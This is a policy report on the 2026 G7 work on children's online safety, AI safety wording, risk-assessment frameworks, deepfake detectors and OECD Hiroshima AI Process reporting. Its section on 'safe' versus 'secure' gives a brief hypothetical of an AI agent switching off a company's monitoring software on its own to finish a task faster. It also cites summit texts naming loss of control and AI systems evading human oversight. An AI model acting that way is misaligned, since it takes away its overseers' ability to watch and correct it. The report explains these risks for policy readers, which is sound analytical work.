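About a week after the Paris meeting, senior Canadian officials told reporters that some members differed on "the proper role of government regulation" and that the leaders were unlikely to agree at Évian on rules against online harms, CTV News reported. As they predicted, the leaders did not agree on such rules. The word "regulation" does not appear in the leaders' call, and the passages on age checks and abuse material both defer to national legal frameworks.

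The officials also doubted there would be a joint communiqué covering every issue, and expected separate statements on single issues. The call on minors was one of these. Issuing it separately helped child safety because a dispute over trade or Ukraine could not hold up the text, but the press can more easily overlook a short statement on its own.

Harrison-Taylor suggests that other leaders held back because the Trump administration distrusts international rules that affect American technology firms. That fits the Canadian briefing. American reluctance limited what the leaders would say together, but it explains less about what governments were prepared to do at home. Britain went much further alone, announcing its ban on 15 June, the day the summit opened.

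### Age limits in Britain, France and the EU

| | French law of July 2026 | New French bill | British plan | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age for an independent account | 15 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Can parents allow it earlier? | No | From 13 | Not under the Australian model it follows | From 13, with restrictions |
| Position in early December 2026 | Struck down before it took effect | Sent to the European Commission | Detailed rules due by the end of the year | With the European Parliament and Council |

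The French and EU limits could eventually become a single limit, because an EU regulation would override a conflicting French law. Britain is outside the EU, so it can set its own.

### Why did France's ban fail?

France had planned to keep under-15s off social media from 1 September 2026, and the plan was well advanced before the G7 ministers met. Laure Miller, a member of the National Assembly, tabled the bill on 18 November 2025, according to *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026), an opinion from the Conseil d'Etat, which advises on French legislation.

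*What France's Under-15 Social Media Ban Means for Europe* (Galissaire, 2026) traces how the bill changed over the next eight months. Miller first wanted to require platforms to refuse to register under-15s and to shut out everyone under 18 between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In January the Conseil d'Etat warned that this could conflict with the Digital Services Act, because EU countries may not add to the duties the Act places on platforms. Miller therefore reworded the ban to apply to children instead of platforms.

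The Conseil d'Etat had also found the ban and the curfew disproportionate. The National Assembly dropped the curfew but kept the ban. In March the Senate replaced the general ban with a blacklist of services closed to under-15s, and allowed them to use other services with a parent's consent. On 6 July the European Commission objected that the bill would create a French enforcement system that overlapped with the EU's. Parliament responded by removing the regulator's powers, and also abandoned the blacklist. On 21 July it passed a general ban with no stated penalty and nobody clearly in charge of enforcing it.

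Opposition members of the Assembly challenged the law before France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, which struck down the ban on 14 August. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026) accepts that protecting children can justify limits on their access to social media, but finds two faults with this law:

- It restricted free expression too much. The ban covered almost any platform where users connect and share content, including services with no established danger to minors. It took no account of a child's maturity, and parents had no way to lift it.
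- It did not protect privacy. Adults would have had to prove their age too, but the law set no conditions or limits on how they would do so.

French lawmakers therefore faced objections under both the constitution and EU law. The Senate's blacklist had partly met the first of the court's concerns, but Parliament dropped it for fear of breaching EU law. On Galissaire's reading, however, the Commission had objected mainly to enforcement and had not said that a blacklist was unlawful in itself. The final ban's compatibility with EU law was never settled, because the French court first decided the case on constitutional grounds.

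The ban was also hard to reconcile with the text that France had steered through the G7. The ministers had asked for age checks that were risk-based, preserved privacy and allowed for parental consent "when needed". The court faulted the law for lacking much the same things. It based its ruling on the French constitution, not the G7 text, but a bill drafted around the first G7 principle would have had a better chance of being upheld.

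President Macron responded by asking for a "legally robust" version as soon as possible, according to Blick's *La France ne bannira pas les réseaux sociaux pour les jeunes*. The rest of the law came into being on 24 August without the ban. On 14 September the government sent a new bill to Brussels. The bill targets addictive features instead of whole platforms and lets parents make exceptions for children between 13 and 15, as Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports. These changes address the court's objections about risk and parents, at least for the older children. The bill's treatment of children under 13 may still be a problem, since the court objected to a ban that left no room for parents' judgement at any age.

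Even if Parliament passes the new bill, it may not apply soon. According to Clubic's *Chatbots, jouets connectés*, the Commission has asked member states to wait at least a year before enforcing national bans, to allow time for a common EU law. Some may not wait; Greece, for example, has passed an age limit of 15 that is due to apply from 1 January 2027. In France, an age limit of 15 was still only an aim in late November, according to Le360's *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans*.

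### Britain's ban for under-16s

Britain's plan is simpler and closer to taking effect. The government intends to copy Australia's list of restricted platforms, which includes Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X, and leave out messaging services such as WhatsApp. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), the government will put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and expects the changes to apply from spring 2027.

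The plan also covers part of Principle 2, on safety by design. Under-16s will face restrictions on livestreaming and on contact with strangers in other services, such as games. Companies will have to switch both features off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. The ministers in Paris had asked for protective defaults without listing many, and Britain intends to make these two compulsory.

Nothing suggests that the G7 text caused the ban. The government attributes it to its consultation, which ran from March to May and in which nine in ten parents who responded supported a ban for under-16s. Respondents were not a random sample, so that figure probably overstates support among all parents. But the strong response explains why a government that had resisted firm wording in Paris could announce a much stricter measure 17 days later.

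The hardest practical question is still how to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. In November the regulator, Ofcom, identified four methods that work at this age: matching a face to photo identification, digital identity services, checks through a bank, and facial age estimation. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods* notes that the available methods need photo identification either as part of the check or as a fallback, so a 16-year-old without any would have to get some before joining. The ministers left this trade-off between accuracy and intrusion open, and Britain seems ready to accept more document checks. Ofcom will publish research on how many children get around the ban within a year of its start.

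Ofcom has also tightened the rules on child abuse material. From early 2027, if Parliament approves, services will have to make more use of software that detects known images and ban users who share such material, according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*. In some cases they will also have to look for new images. The leaders demanded similar measures at Évian, but Ofcom had already proposed such measures in June 2025.

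### The EU's KIDS Act

The most ambitious response is the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September. It would turn much of what the ministers asked for into law. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU plan seeks sweeping restrictions on under-18s' use of social media*, platforms would have to keep out children under 13 and allow those aged 13 and 14 only a "mini account", set up through a parent's account and limited to an hour a day. From 15, children could open their own accounts.

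The design rules would protect everyone under 18. For minors, they would ban feeds based on profiling, scrolling without stopping points, and notifications during sleeping hours. Services would have to make minors' accounts private by default and block unsolicited contact from strangers. AI companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors and could not simulate relationships in ways that create emotional dependency.

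The Commission's version is much easier to check than the ministers' sentence against maximising engagement, because an inspector can see whether a feed uses a profile of the user or whether a video list ever stops. Very large platforms would also have to submit a compliance plan to the Commission and an independent auditor, although the ministers had not asked for a plan or an auditor.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* argues for a single age limit on the grounds that it would remove differences between national laws that hinder the single market. The law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *Minors’ Access To Social Media* (2026) notes that the regulation would apply directly in every member state and override conflicting national rules, so France would have to make its new bill consistent with it.

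If the KIDS Act and the G7 principles are connected, the influence ran mainly from the EU to the G7. In September 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised an expert panel on children and social media. According to Digital Watch's *EU welcomes G7 adoption of online child protection principles*, the principles build on existing EU measures, including the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Commission is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the dates support this account.

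The proposal could still change considerably or stall. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and of member states' governments, and most of the companies it would affect are American. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* had warned in the summer that such a law could cause new trade friction with the United States. The G7 text gives the Commission a modest argument in that dispute, since Washington has accepted the general aim of protecting minors by design, though not the means of achieving it.

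### The other members

The KIDS Act would bind Germany and Italy as well as France. Germany and Italy were both working on protecting children online before the May declaration. Germany appointed an expert commission on the subject in September 2025. Italy has required age checks on pornography sites since November 2025. It also joined the European Commission's age-verification tool project that year, and HealthStat.gr's *Social media* lists it as one of seven countries helping.

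Canada was considering a ban similar to Australia's at the time of the Évian summit, according to Harrison-Taylor. UNICEF had already counted Canada in March among the places discussing an age limit, so this debate also predates the principles. An earlier Canadian bill on online harms, introduced in 2024, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

In the United States, federal law has long required services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. States such as Florida have gone further. A 2024 Florida law bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. Technology companies challenged it in court. An American official could cite either the federal or the Florida law as consistent with the principles, even if Congress did nothing new.

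Japan relies more on filtering. A 2008 law requires mobile phone companies to provide filters for users under 18 unless a parent declines them. These filters resemble the parental tools in Principle 4, but they do little about the design of apps that children are allowed to use. The measures described here for all five countries predate the Paris text, so it cannot have influenced them, though it might influence later ones.

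### Have companies responded?

It would be difficult to prove that a platform had changed its product because of the principles, since companies do not have to report on them and usually also have a law to comply with. If Instagram switches off contact from strangers for British 16-year-olds next spring, it will be following British rules. In June, TechSpot's *UK confirms social media ban for kids is coming* (2026) covered public replies by Meta, YouTube and Snapchat, which were also about the British ban.

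AI companies have made a more specific promise, but to France rather than the G7. OpenAI and Anthropic were due to sign a voluntary charter on 10 November at the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. Macron said signatories would accept the principle of auditing and certifying models before putting them "in the hands of children". The charter also provides for independent evaluations and access to data, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

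These promises go beyond the Évian call, in which the leaders asked for safer settings but not for approval before release. Macron has been vague about the consequences of failing an audit. He wants to ban uses of AI that endanger children, but he named none in the interview that launched the charter. AI toys are one candidate for a ban, and the French presidency wants to look into them. In 2025 the maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear, withdrew it from sale after testers found that it suggested sexual role-play and told them where to find knives at home.

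### Has the scientific initiative begun?

France has kept its promise in the literal sense. It promised only to start discussions, and Le Hénanff proposed the international research platform in October, though the G7 had not yet agreed to it.

In France, Macron asked a committee of two psychiatrists and a computer scientist to study how AI affects children's mental health and their risk of dependence. He was due to receive its recommendations on the day of the charter. The charter's provisions on data could help the G7 project, which is meant to track the effects of social media and screens across countries, but neither the charter nor the committee's work replaces that project.

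## What does the Declaration say about AI safety?

The ministers recognise that AI systems can have dangerous flaws and that malicious people could use the systems for cyberattacks and weapons. They set no limits and ask nothing specific of the companies that build the systems. Much of the passage, headed "Promoting Secure AI", is about the benefits of AI. The only new process the ministers promise is a discussion of how to compare ways of assessing AI risk.

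### Which risks did the ministers name?

The G7 ministers first discuss productivity, public services, science and healthcare, then write that AI systems "may introduce and be subject to certain risks". For example, a hospital's AI system introduces a risk if it ranks urgent patients too low, and is subject to one if a hacker can get into it. The ministers mention design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as causes. They also mention deliberate misuse for malicious cyber activity and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

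The ministers introduce the causes with "for example", so the list is not exhaustive. A government could argue that a model pursuing a goal its developers never intended has a design flaw. But the ministers do not mention loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They also leave out nuclear weapons, which experts usually group with the other three (chemical, biological and radiological) as "CBRN".

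The ministers propose to address these risks through a "pro-innovation approach", governments that understand advanced AI, and technology that builds resilience. They do not say when a model would be too dangerous to release, who should test it or what should happen after a bad result. If a company discovered that its new model could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, the Declaration would not ask it to delay the release or tell a government. The ministers rely instead on companies' voluntary reports under the Hiroshima AI Process.

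Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) describes this as a choice to try to understand the threats from AI rather than slow its spread. That is a fair description, but understanding the threats only helps if someone acts on them.

### From "safe" to "secure"

In AI policy, "safety" usually covers any serious harm a system might cause, including by accident or through its own behaviour, while "security" more often means protection against people who attack or misuse the system. If a hacker tricks an AI agent into switching off a company's monitoring software, that is a security failure. If the agent switches the software off unprompted to finish a task faster, most specialists would call that a safety failure, since there is no attacker.

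The change of vocabulary began before the Paris meeting. In its 2023 Hiroshima documents, the G7 called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. By December 2025, in Montréal, the G7 ministers were using the phrase "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", which their colleagues in Paris repeated. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

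The international network that links these institutes also changed its name. It began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members still test advanced models, so the new name reflects politics more than a change in their work.

The members can still describe the Paris text differently at home. France's heading was "Promouvoir une IA sûre", and *sûre* can mean safe or secure. Britain used "AI safety", but its government's press release described the agreement as guarding against "misuse and vulnerabilities", which is closer to security.

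One piece of G7 work fits the narrower word exactly. In mid-May the group's cybersecurity officials published a list, which Germany and Italy had negotiated, of the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI. This is an inventory of a system's components. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital or bank can check its inventories to see which of its systems contain it. The declaration of 27 May (G7, 2026) presents the list as a way to identify vulnerabilities quickly. An inventory would help much less if a model behaved unexpectedly even though all its components were sound.

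### How does it compare with Bletchley and Seoul?

All G7 members had already backed stronger language in the declarations from the first two international summits on AI risks, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Limits or tests for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Named, as "unintended issues of control" | Encourages safety testing; no limits |
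| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, among others | Named, as evading human oversight | Governments to help develop risk thresholds |
| Montréal declaration, 2025 | None | Not named | None |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Not named | None; discussions on comparing assessments |

At Seoul, 16 companies also promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. These promises were voluntary too, but they covered what a company should do when a test goes badly.

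The Paris ministers went further on AI safety than Montréal had, but not as far as Seoul. The French government acknowledged the longer trend in its press kit, writing that AI safety had been a matter of consensus in 2023 and 2024 but that international discussions had since turned towards innovation.

France's list of misuses included explosives, which are missing from the Declaration. France had also wanted the members to recognise that AI-made content can be used for disinformation and can violate people's dignity. The ministers mentioned deception and fraud only as a reason for detecting such content, and they dealt with intimate images in the passage on minors.

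France's larger aim was for AI safety to be treated as a "global common good", meaning that every country benefits when AI is safe, none can guarantee it alone, and any country that neglects it puts the others at risk. France therefore wrote that the protection offered by the EU's AI Act should extend beyond Europe, so that nobody gains an advantage from looser rules. The Trump administration was unlikely to accept this. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance had attacked the EU's "excessive regulation" at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Declaration includes neither the idea of a common good nor the extension of European rules.

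### Why can the same model get two different ratings?

The declaration's one new process is a set of discussions to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". The ministers promise to start these discussions during France's presidency with the OECD, members of the measurement network and others. Many developers have such a framework, a set of internal rules that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them.

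Two frameworks from the spring of 2025 show how far such rules can differ:

| Capability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Rated "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Stricter safeguards if it significantly helps people with basic technical training |
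| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Under study, with no threshold | Same threshold as for chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Rated "High" if the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Under study, with no formal threshold |

If a model could break into a well-defended network by itself but couldn't provide useful information about weapons, OpenAI would have rated it "High" and needed adequate safeguards before releasing it, while Anthropic's policy would not have required a higher level of protection. The results would be reversed for a model that could help build a radiological device but was poor at hacking. Companies also revise these rules often, so one company's ratings may not be comparable from year to year.

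The companies could disagree even if they used the same categories. In 2025 Anthropic asked volunteers to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had its model Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. A company whose limit is a fivefold improvement would accept the model, but one whose limit is a score of 50% would not.

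Companies must also decide how much proof they need before treating a model as having crossed a threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Another developer might have waited for clear evidence and given the same model a lower rating. Outsiders can easily misread such decisions. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* cited the classification as a sign that companies were dealing with models that exceed dangerous thresholds, although Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 did.

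Testers could make ratings comparable by agreeing on the tasks, what the comparison group may use and how hard to push the model, and by publishing the results in one format. Each company or government could still apply its own limits to those results, so the G7 would not need to persuade every company to adopt the same ones.

The measurement network is a sensible place to work this out, because its members are technical bodies that already run tests together. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same Meta model. Of the G7 countries, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. The network has no power over companies, and comparable ratings do not in themselves make a model safer, but they would let governments see which developers apply the weakest standards. The ministers also had a commercial purpose, since they hoped the discussions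 would promote innovation and adoption. A company that sells in seven countries would save money if one set of tests satisfied all of them.

### How does the French Meta-detector work?

The ministers also plan to continue expert discussions on detecting synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video made by AI. They say these discussions may help improve France's Meta-detector, an open-source tool that combines several existing detectors. Two French public bodies built it: PEReN, a team of data scientists that supports regulators, and Viginum, which monitors foreign interference online. France had invited the other G7 members to contribute to it, but the ministers did not promise to.

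A detector is usually a model trained on examples of genuine and AI-made content. It learns to recognize statistical traces, such as regular patterns in the fine detail of an image or unusually predictable word choices in a text. It tends to work best on content from the generators in its training data and may miss the output of a new one. The Meta-detector runs a file through several detectors so a user can compare the results.

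Suppose three image detectors each catch 80% of AI-made images and wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones, and that their mistakes are independent of one another. A fact-checker runs 1,000 images through them, of which 50 are AI-made:

| Rule for flagging an image | AI-made images caught (of 50) | Genuine images wrongly flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 40 | 95 |
| Any of the three | 50 | 257 |
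| At least two of the three | 45 | 27 |
| All three | 26 | 1 |

The two-out-of-three rule beats a single detector on both counts. Even so, more than a third of the images it flags are genuine, because genuine images far outnumber generated ones. The improvement depends on the detectors making different mistakes. If developers trained them on similar data, a new image generator could fool all three, and combining them would add little.

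France gave no accuracy figures for the Meta-detector in its press kit. Other detectors have done poorly in published tests, though most of those tests predate current models. OpenAI's text detector, released in January 2023, caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it six months later. The same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven text detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly classified an average of 61% of the essays as AI-written. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a benchmark of fake images, audio and video that circulated on social media in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors did 45% to 50% worse on it than on older academic test sets.

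Such a tool can help an analyst decide which videos to examine more closely, but it is a poor basis for automatically removing posts or accusing a student of cheating. Experts could improve it by sharing samples from new generators, so the cooperation is worthwhile even if the ministers committed only to talking.

### What became of the discussions by December?

France held discussions, but they had not produced a common way of comparing risk assessments. At their video meeting on 20 October, the digital ministers also discussed the most capable, or "frontier", AI models with the OECD. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the French chair's statement afterwards named unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, which the May text had not. The statement also recorded a discussion of measures developers could take at every stage, including before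 release. It suggested using the measurement network's work, and mentioned a high-level group as one option for coordinating the G7's separate work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs.

France could not get every member's approval, which a chair's statement does not need. Le Hénanff told the French Senate that France had sought a commitment to a group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), a summary of a Politico Europe report, says that the United States would not join the other six in a joint statement and wanted to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France planned to try again in December.

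On 9 November, France obtained firmer wording outside the G7. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as the first signatories. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format. The declaration also names loss of control and gives the measurement network a role in making results comparable, so it comes closest to what the ministers had promised in May to discuss.

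Canada and France were the only G7 signatories. The British and Japanese leaders took part in the talks beforehand, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Canada and France published slightly different versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas needing urgent results, a word the Canadian version omits.

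The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on the same day and the next. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) confirms that the United States took part. According to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026), the ministers warned in that declaration that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, and they called for stronger security in AI governance.

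### Was naming the risks an achievement?

Those who think so can point to how little the United States had recently been willing to sign. In February 2025, it and Britain refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that more than 60 governments, including China's, supported. The Montréal declaration of December 2025 named no form of misuse. Less than six months later, the same American administration accepted a text that mentions biological and chemical capabilities, so the governments now agree on a danger and can at least start to discuss what to do about it.

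The United States could sign without changing its position, because its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already warned of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and of new security vulnerabilities. The Declaration covers most of the same risks and goes no further. France got the United States to restate its existing position jointly with other countries, which is useful but a smaller success than it first appears. Since the American plan mentions explosives, the United States probably did not object to the word "explosives" on principle.

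The main evidence that the declaration fell behind events came two weeks later, on 12 June, when Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an American order that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, the White House cited national security, and cybersecurity experts feared that Mythos could help attackers as well as defenders. The G7 leaders spent part of their summit discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the restrictions. The declaration their ministers had just agreed on did not address who should have access to such a model or how to decide whether it was dangerous.

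Some in the industry wanted more than the ministers had offered. At the summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere said the consensus in the room was "we need something".

The ministers could not have foreseen the order against Anthropic, and the United States would probably have refused a stronger text in May, as it did in October. This excuses the lack of a testing body better than it excuses the failure to mention loss of control, which the American government had been willing to name in 2023 and 2024. A shared test would probably not have changed the June decision, since Washington made it alone. But Anthropic said that the security concern did not justify the measures, and comparable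 test results would have given the other six governments some evidence of their own for judging who was right.

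## How does company reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process work?

Organisations that build or use advanced AI fill in a questionnaire about how they manage its risks, and the OECD publishes their answers without checking whether they are true. The ministers rely on these reports instead of safety requirements. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had each reported twice, while Meta and xAI had never reported.

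### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan. On 30 October that year, its leaders agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history of the initiative by an American non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, lists the code's 11 voluntary actions. In brief, they are:

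1. identify risks and reduce them
2. watch for vulnerabilities after release
3. report publicly on AI systems
4. share information about risks and incidents
5. adopt policies for governing AI and managing its risks
6. invest in security
7. help people recognise AI-made content
8. carry out safety research
9. use AI on global challenges
10. develop technical standards
11. safeguard the data that goes into AI systems

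At first, nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers asked the OECD for ways to monitor it. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries that summer and launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025. In December 2025, G7 ministers meeting in Montréal asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework at a side event in Paris on 28 May 2026, the day before the ministers adopted the Declaration.

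The questionnaire has seven sections, each tied to particular actions in the code. For instance, the code encourages companies to help people recognise AI-made content, so the OECD asks in the fifth section whether a company uses labels or watermarks. Anyone can read the company's answer on the OECD's website.

### What does the OECD check?

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OECD staff check that a reporting organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Staff do not assess the substance of the answers. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

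Organisations that report can appear on the "HAIP Brand" list on the OECD's website. The OECD states that listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. It can remove an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, has given inaccurate information or has acted contrary to its report. The OECD does not verify reports, so a journalist, researcher or employee would usually have to discover the inaccuracy or contradiction first.

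The rule on yearly updates is easier to apply because it only requires checking dates. By the end of November 2026, nine organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported for more than a year. Their old reports were still in the OECD's public register, but that does not show whether the organisations were still included under the brand.

The entry requirements are low enough that Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea was one of the first organisations to report. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that filling in the form takes three to four hours, which is little time for a large company but a fair amount for a firm with five employees.

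### What did version 2.0 change?

The biggest change in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is the format. Version 1 had 39 questions, nearly all of which organisations answered in their own words. Version 2 has 31 numbered questions, most with boxes to tick and room for an explanation. The seven sections stayed the same.

Organisations now state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI systems made by others, and symbols mark the questions the OECD recommends for each role. The OECD recommends 22 questions for deployers and 30 each for model developers and application developers, with 29 of the 30 the same for both types of developer.

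The OECD presented version 2.0 as easier for small and medium-sized enterprises, but they have no separate form. A firm with five employees gets the same questions as Microsoft if it has the same role. The tick-box answers should still save it time, and it can skip questions meant for other roles.

After most questions, organisations can name the tools or metrics they use from the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, or suggest new ones. A small company that doesn't know how to test a system for bias could look up what similar companies use.

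Version 1 had no questions on AI agents, but version 2.0 does. A bank that uses an AI agent to handle customers' refund requests, for example, would report whether it limits what the agent can do, requires human approval for sensitive actions, monitors the agent and logs its actions. It could also tick "not currently implemented". A reader might learn that a human has to approve some refunds, but not whether approval is required from €50 or €5,000.

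The OECD also added a question on how organisations decide that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". The answers could help with the ministers' plan to make risk assessments comparable. However, an organisation without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead, and the 31 questions include no request for a test score or the number of incidents in the past year.

The questionnaire does not mention children, which is another gap given what the ministers adopted the next day. It mentions non-consensual intimate imagery only once, as an example in a question about copyright.

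### What does a reader learn from Anthropic's report?

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for version 1, shows that a complete report can contain little information. Anthropic answered all 39 questions, but 33 of the answers are little more than references to other pages on its website. For example, when the OECD asked how Anthropic tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development, the company named the relevant section of its "Transparency Hub".

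The other six answers have some substance. A reader learns that Anthropic:

- uses reports of incidents, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks
- publishes a document on safety and capabilities with each model release
- trains all staff in security and privacy when they join and every year afterwards
- has signed an agreement with other AI developers on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities

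The report does not cover what Anthropic's tests found, how many incidents it had or who can stop a release. One question has five parts, including how often the company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic responded to all five parts with one sentence naming two sections of its website.

An AI developer's own safety documents can be far more detailed than any questionnaire, so referring readers to them doesn't necessarily hide information. But a company can change its website at any time. The report dates from April 2025, and the latest model it mentions is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a reader who follows its references now may find different policies for different models. That defeats one purpose of yearly reports, which is to show what has changed.

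OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is more informative on the same question about testing. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its release. It also named outside groups that had tested its models, including the American and British government institutes. Like Anthropic, OpenAI left most of the results to other documents, so the report shows that it took testing seriously but not how well the model did.

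### How many organisations have reported?

The OECD (2026) said that "more than 50 organisations" had pledged to report using version 2.0, and published a list of 56. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57. Press accounts of the Paris meeting described the 56 as new companies. This was wrong mainly because 16 of them had already reported in 2025, but also because some are not companies, such as the Korean school and CEA, a French public research body.

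Pledging and reporting do not match for several of the best-known developers:

| Developer | Pledged to use version 2.0 | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No |

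Only 21 of the 56 had a 2026 report in the register by the end of November. Of the 16 organisations that had reported before, 11 did so again, compared with 10 of the 40 newcomers. The remaining 35 have not necessarily broken their commitment, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. In the first round, all 13 companies that Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* named as early supporters reported, though Amazon did not do so until the end of October 2025.

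The OECD published the reports without submission dates, so the exact number it had received by 1 September 2026, its cut-off for the next analysis, is unknown. It published 31 together on 2 October and four more in November. Of the 31, 16 are labelled second quarter and 15 third quarter. If those labels show when organisations submitted their reports, as the 2025 entries suggest, the OECD had received between 16 and 31 by the cut-off.

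A 2025 study of the first round covered the 20 reports published by the end of May 2025. Another five came between October and December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page wrongly describes all 25 as analysed in the study.

The second round was larger, mostly because more organisations from France, the host country, took part. Ten of the 19 organisations that reported for the first time in 2026 were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in 2025. The register included no organisations from Britain or Italy, even though Italy had started work on the framework during its G7 presidency.

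### How good were the first reports?

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a fairly positive assessment based on the first 20 reports. The OECD (2025) said in its announcement that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as deliberately attacking their own systems and using AI tools to understand how models behave. Because these findings rely on what companies said about themselves, they can show which methods are popular but not whether the methods work.

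The same analysis showed that the reports varied widely. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) attributed this partly to the unstructured questionnaire and noted that many organisations said EU law influenced how they govern AI. If it did, some of the practices described in these voluntary reports exist because a law requires them or soon will.

The most thorough independent assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. The researchers read the 24 reports published by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They saw value in the framework but found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify".

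One problem was that the reports covered different things. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one wrote mainly about particular models and ten combined the two. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 and Microsoft's at 60. About a third of organisations relied heavily on links. Developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones because they pointed to documents they had already published.

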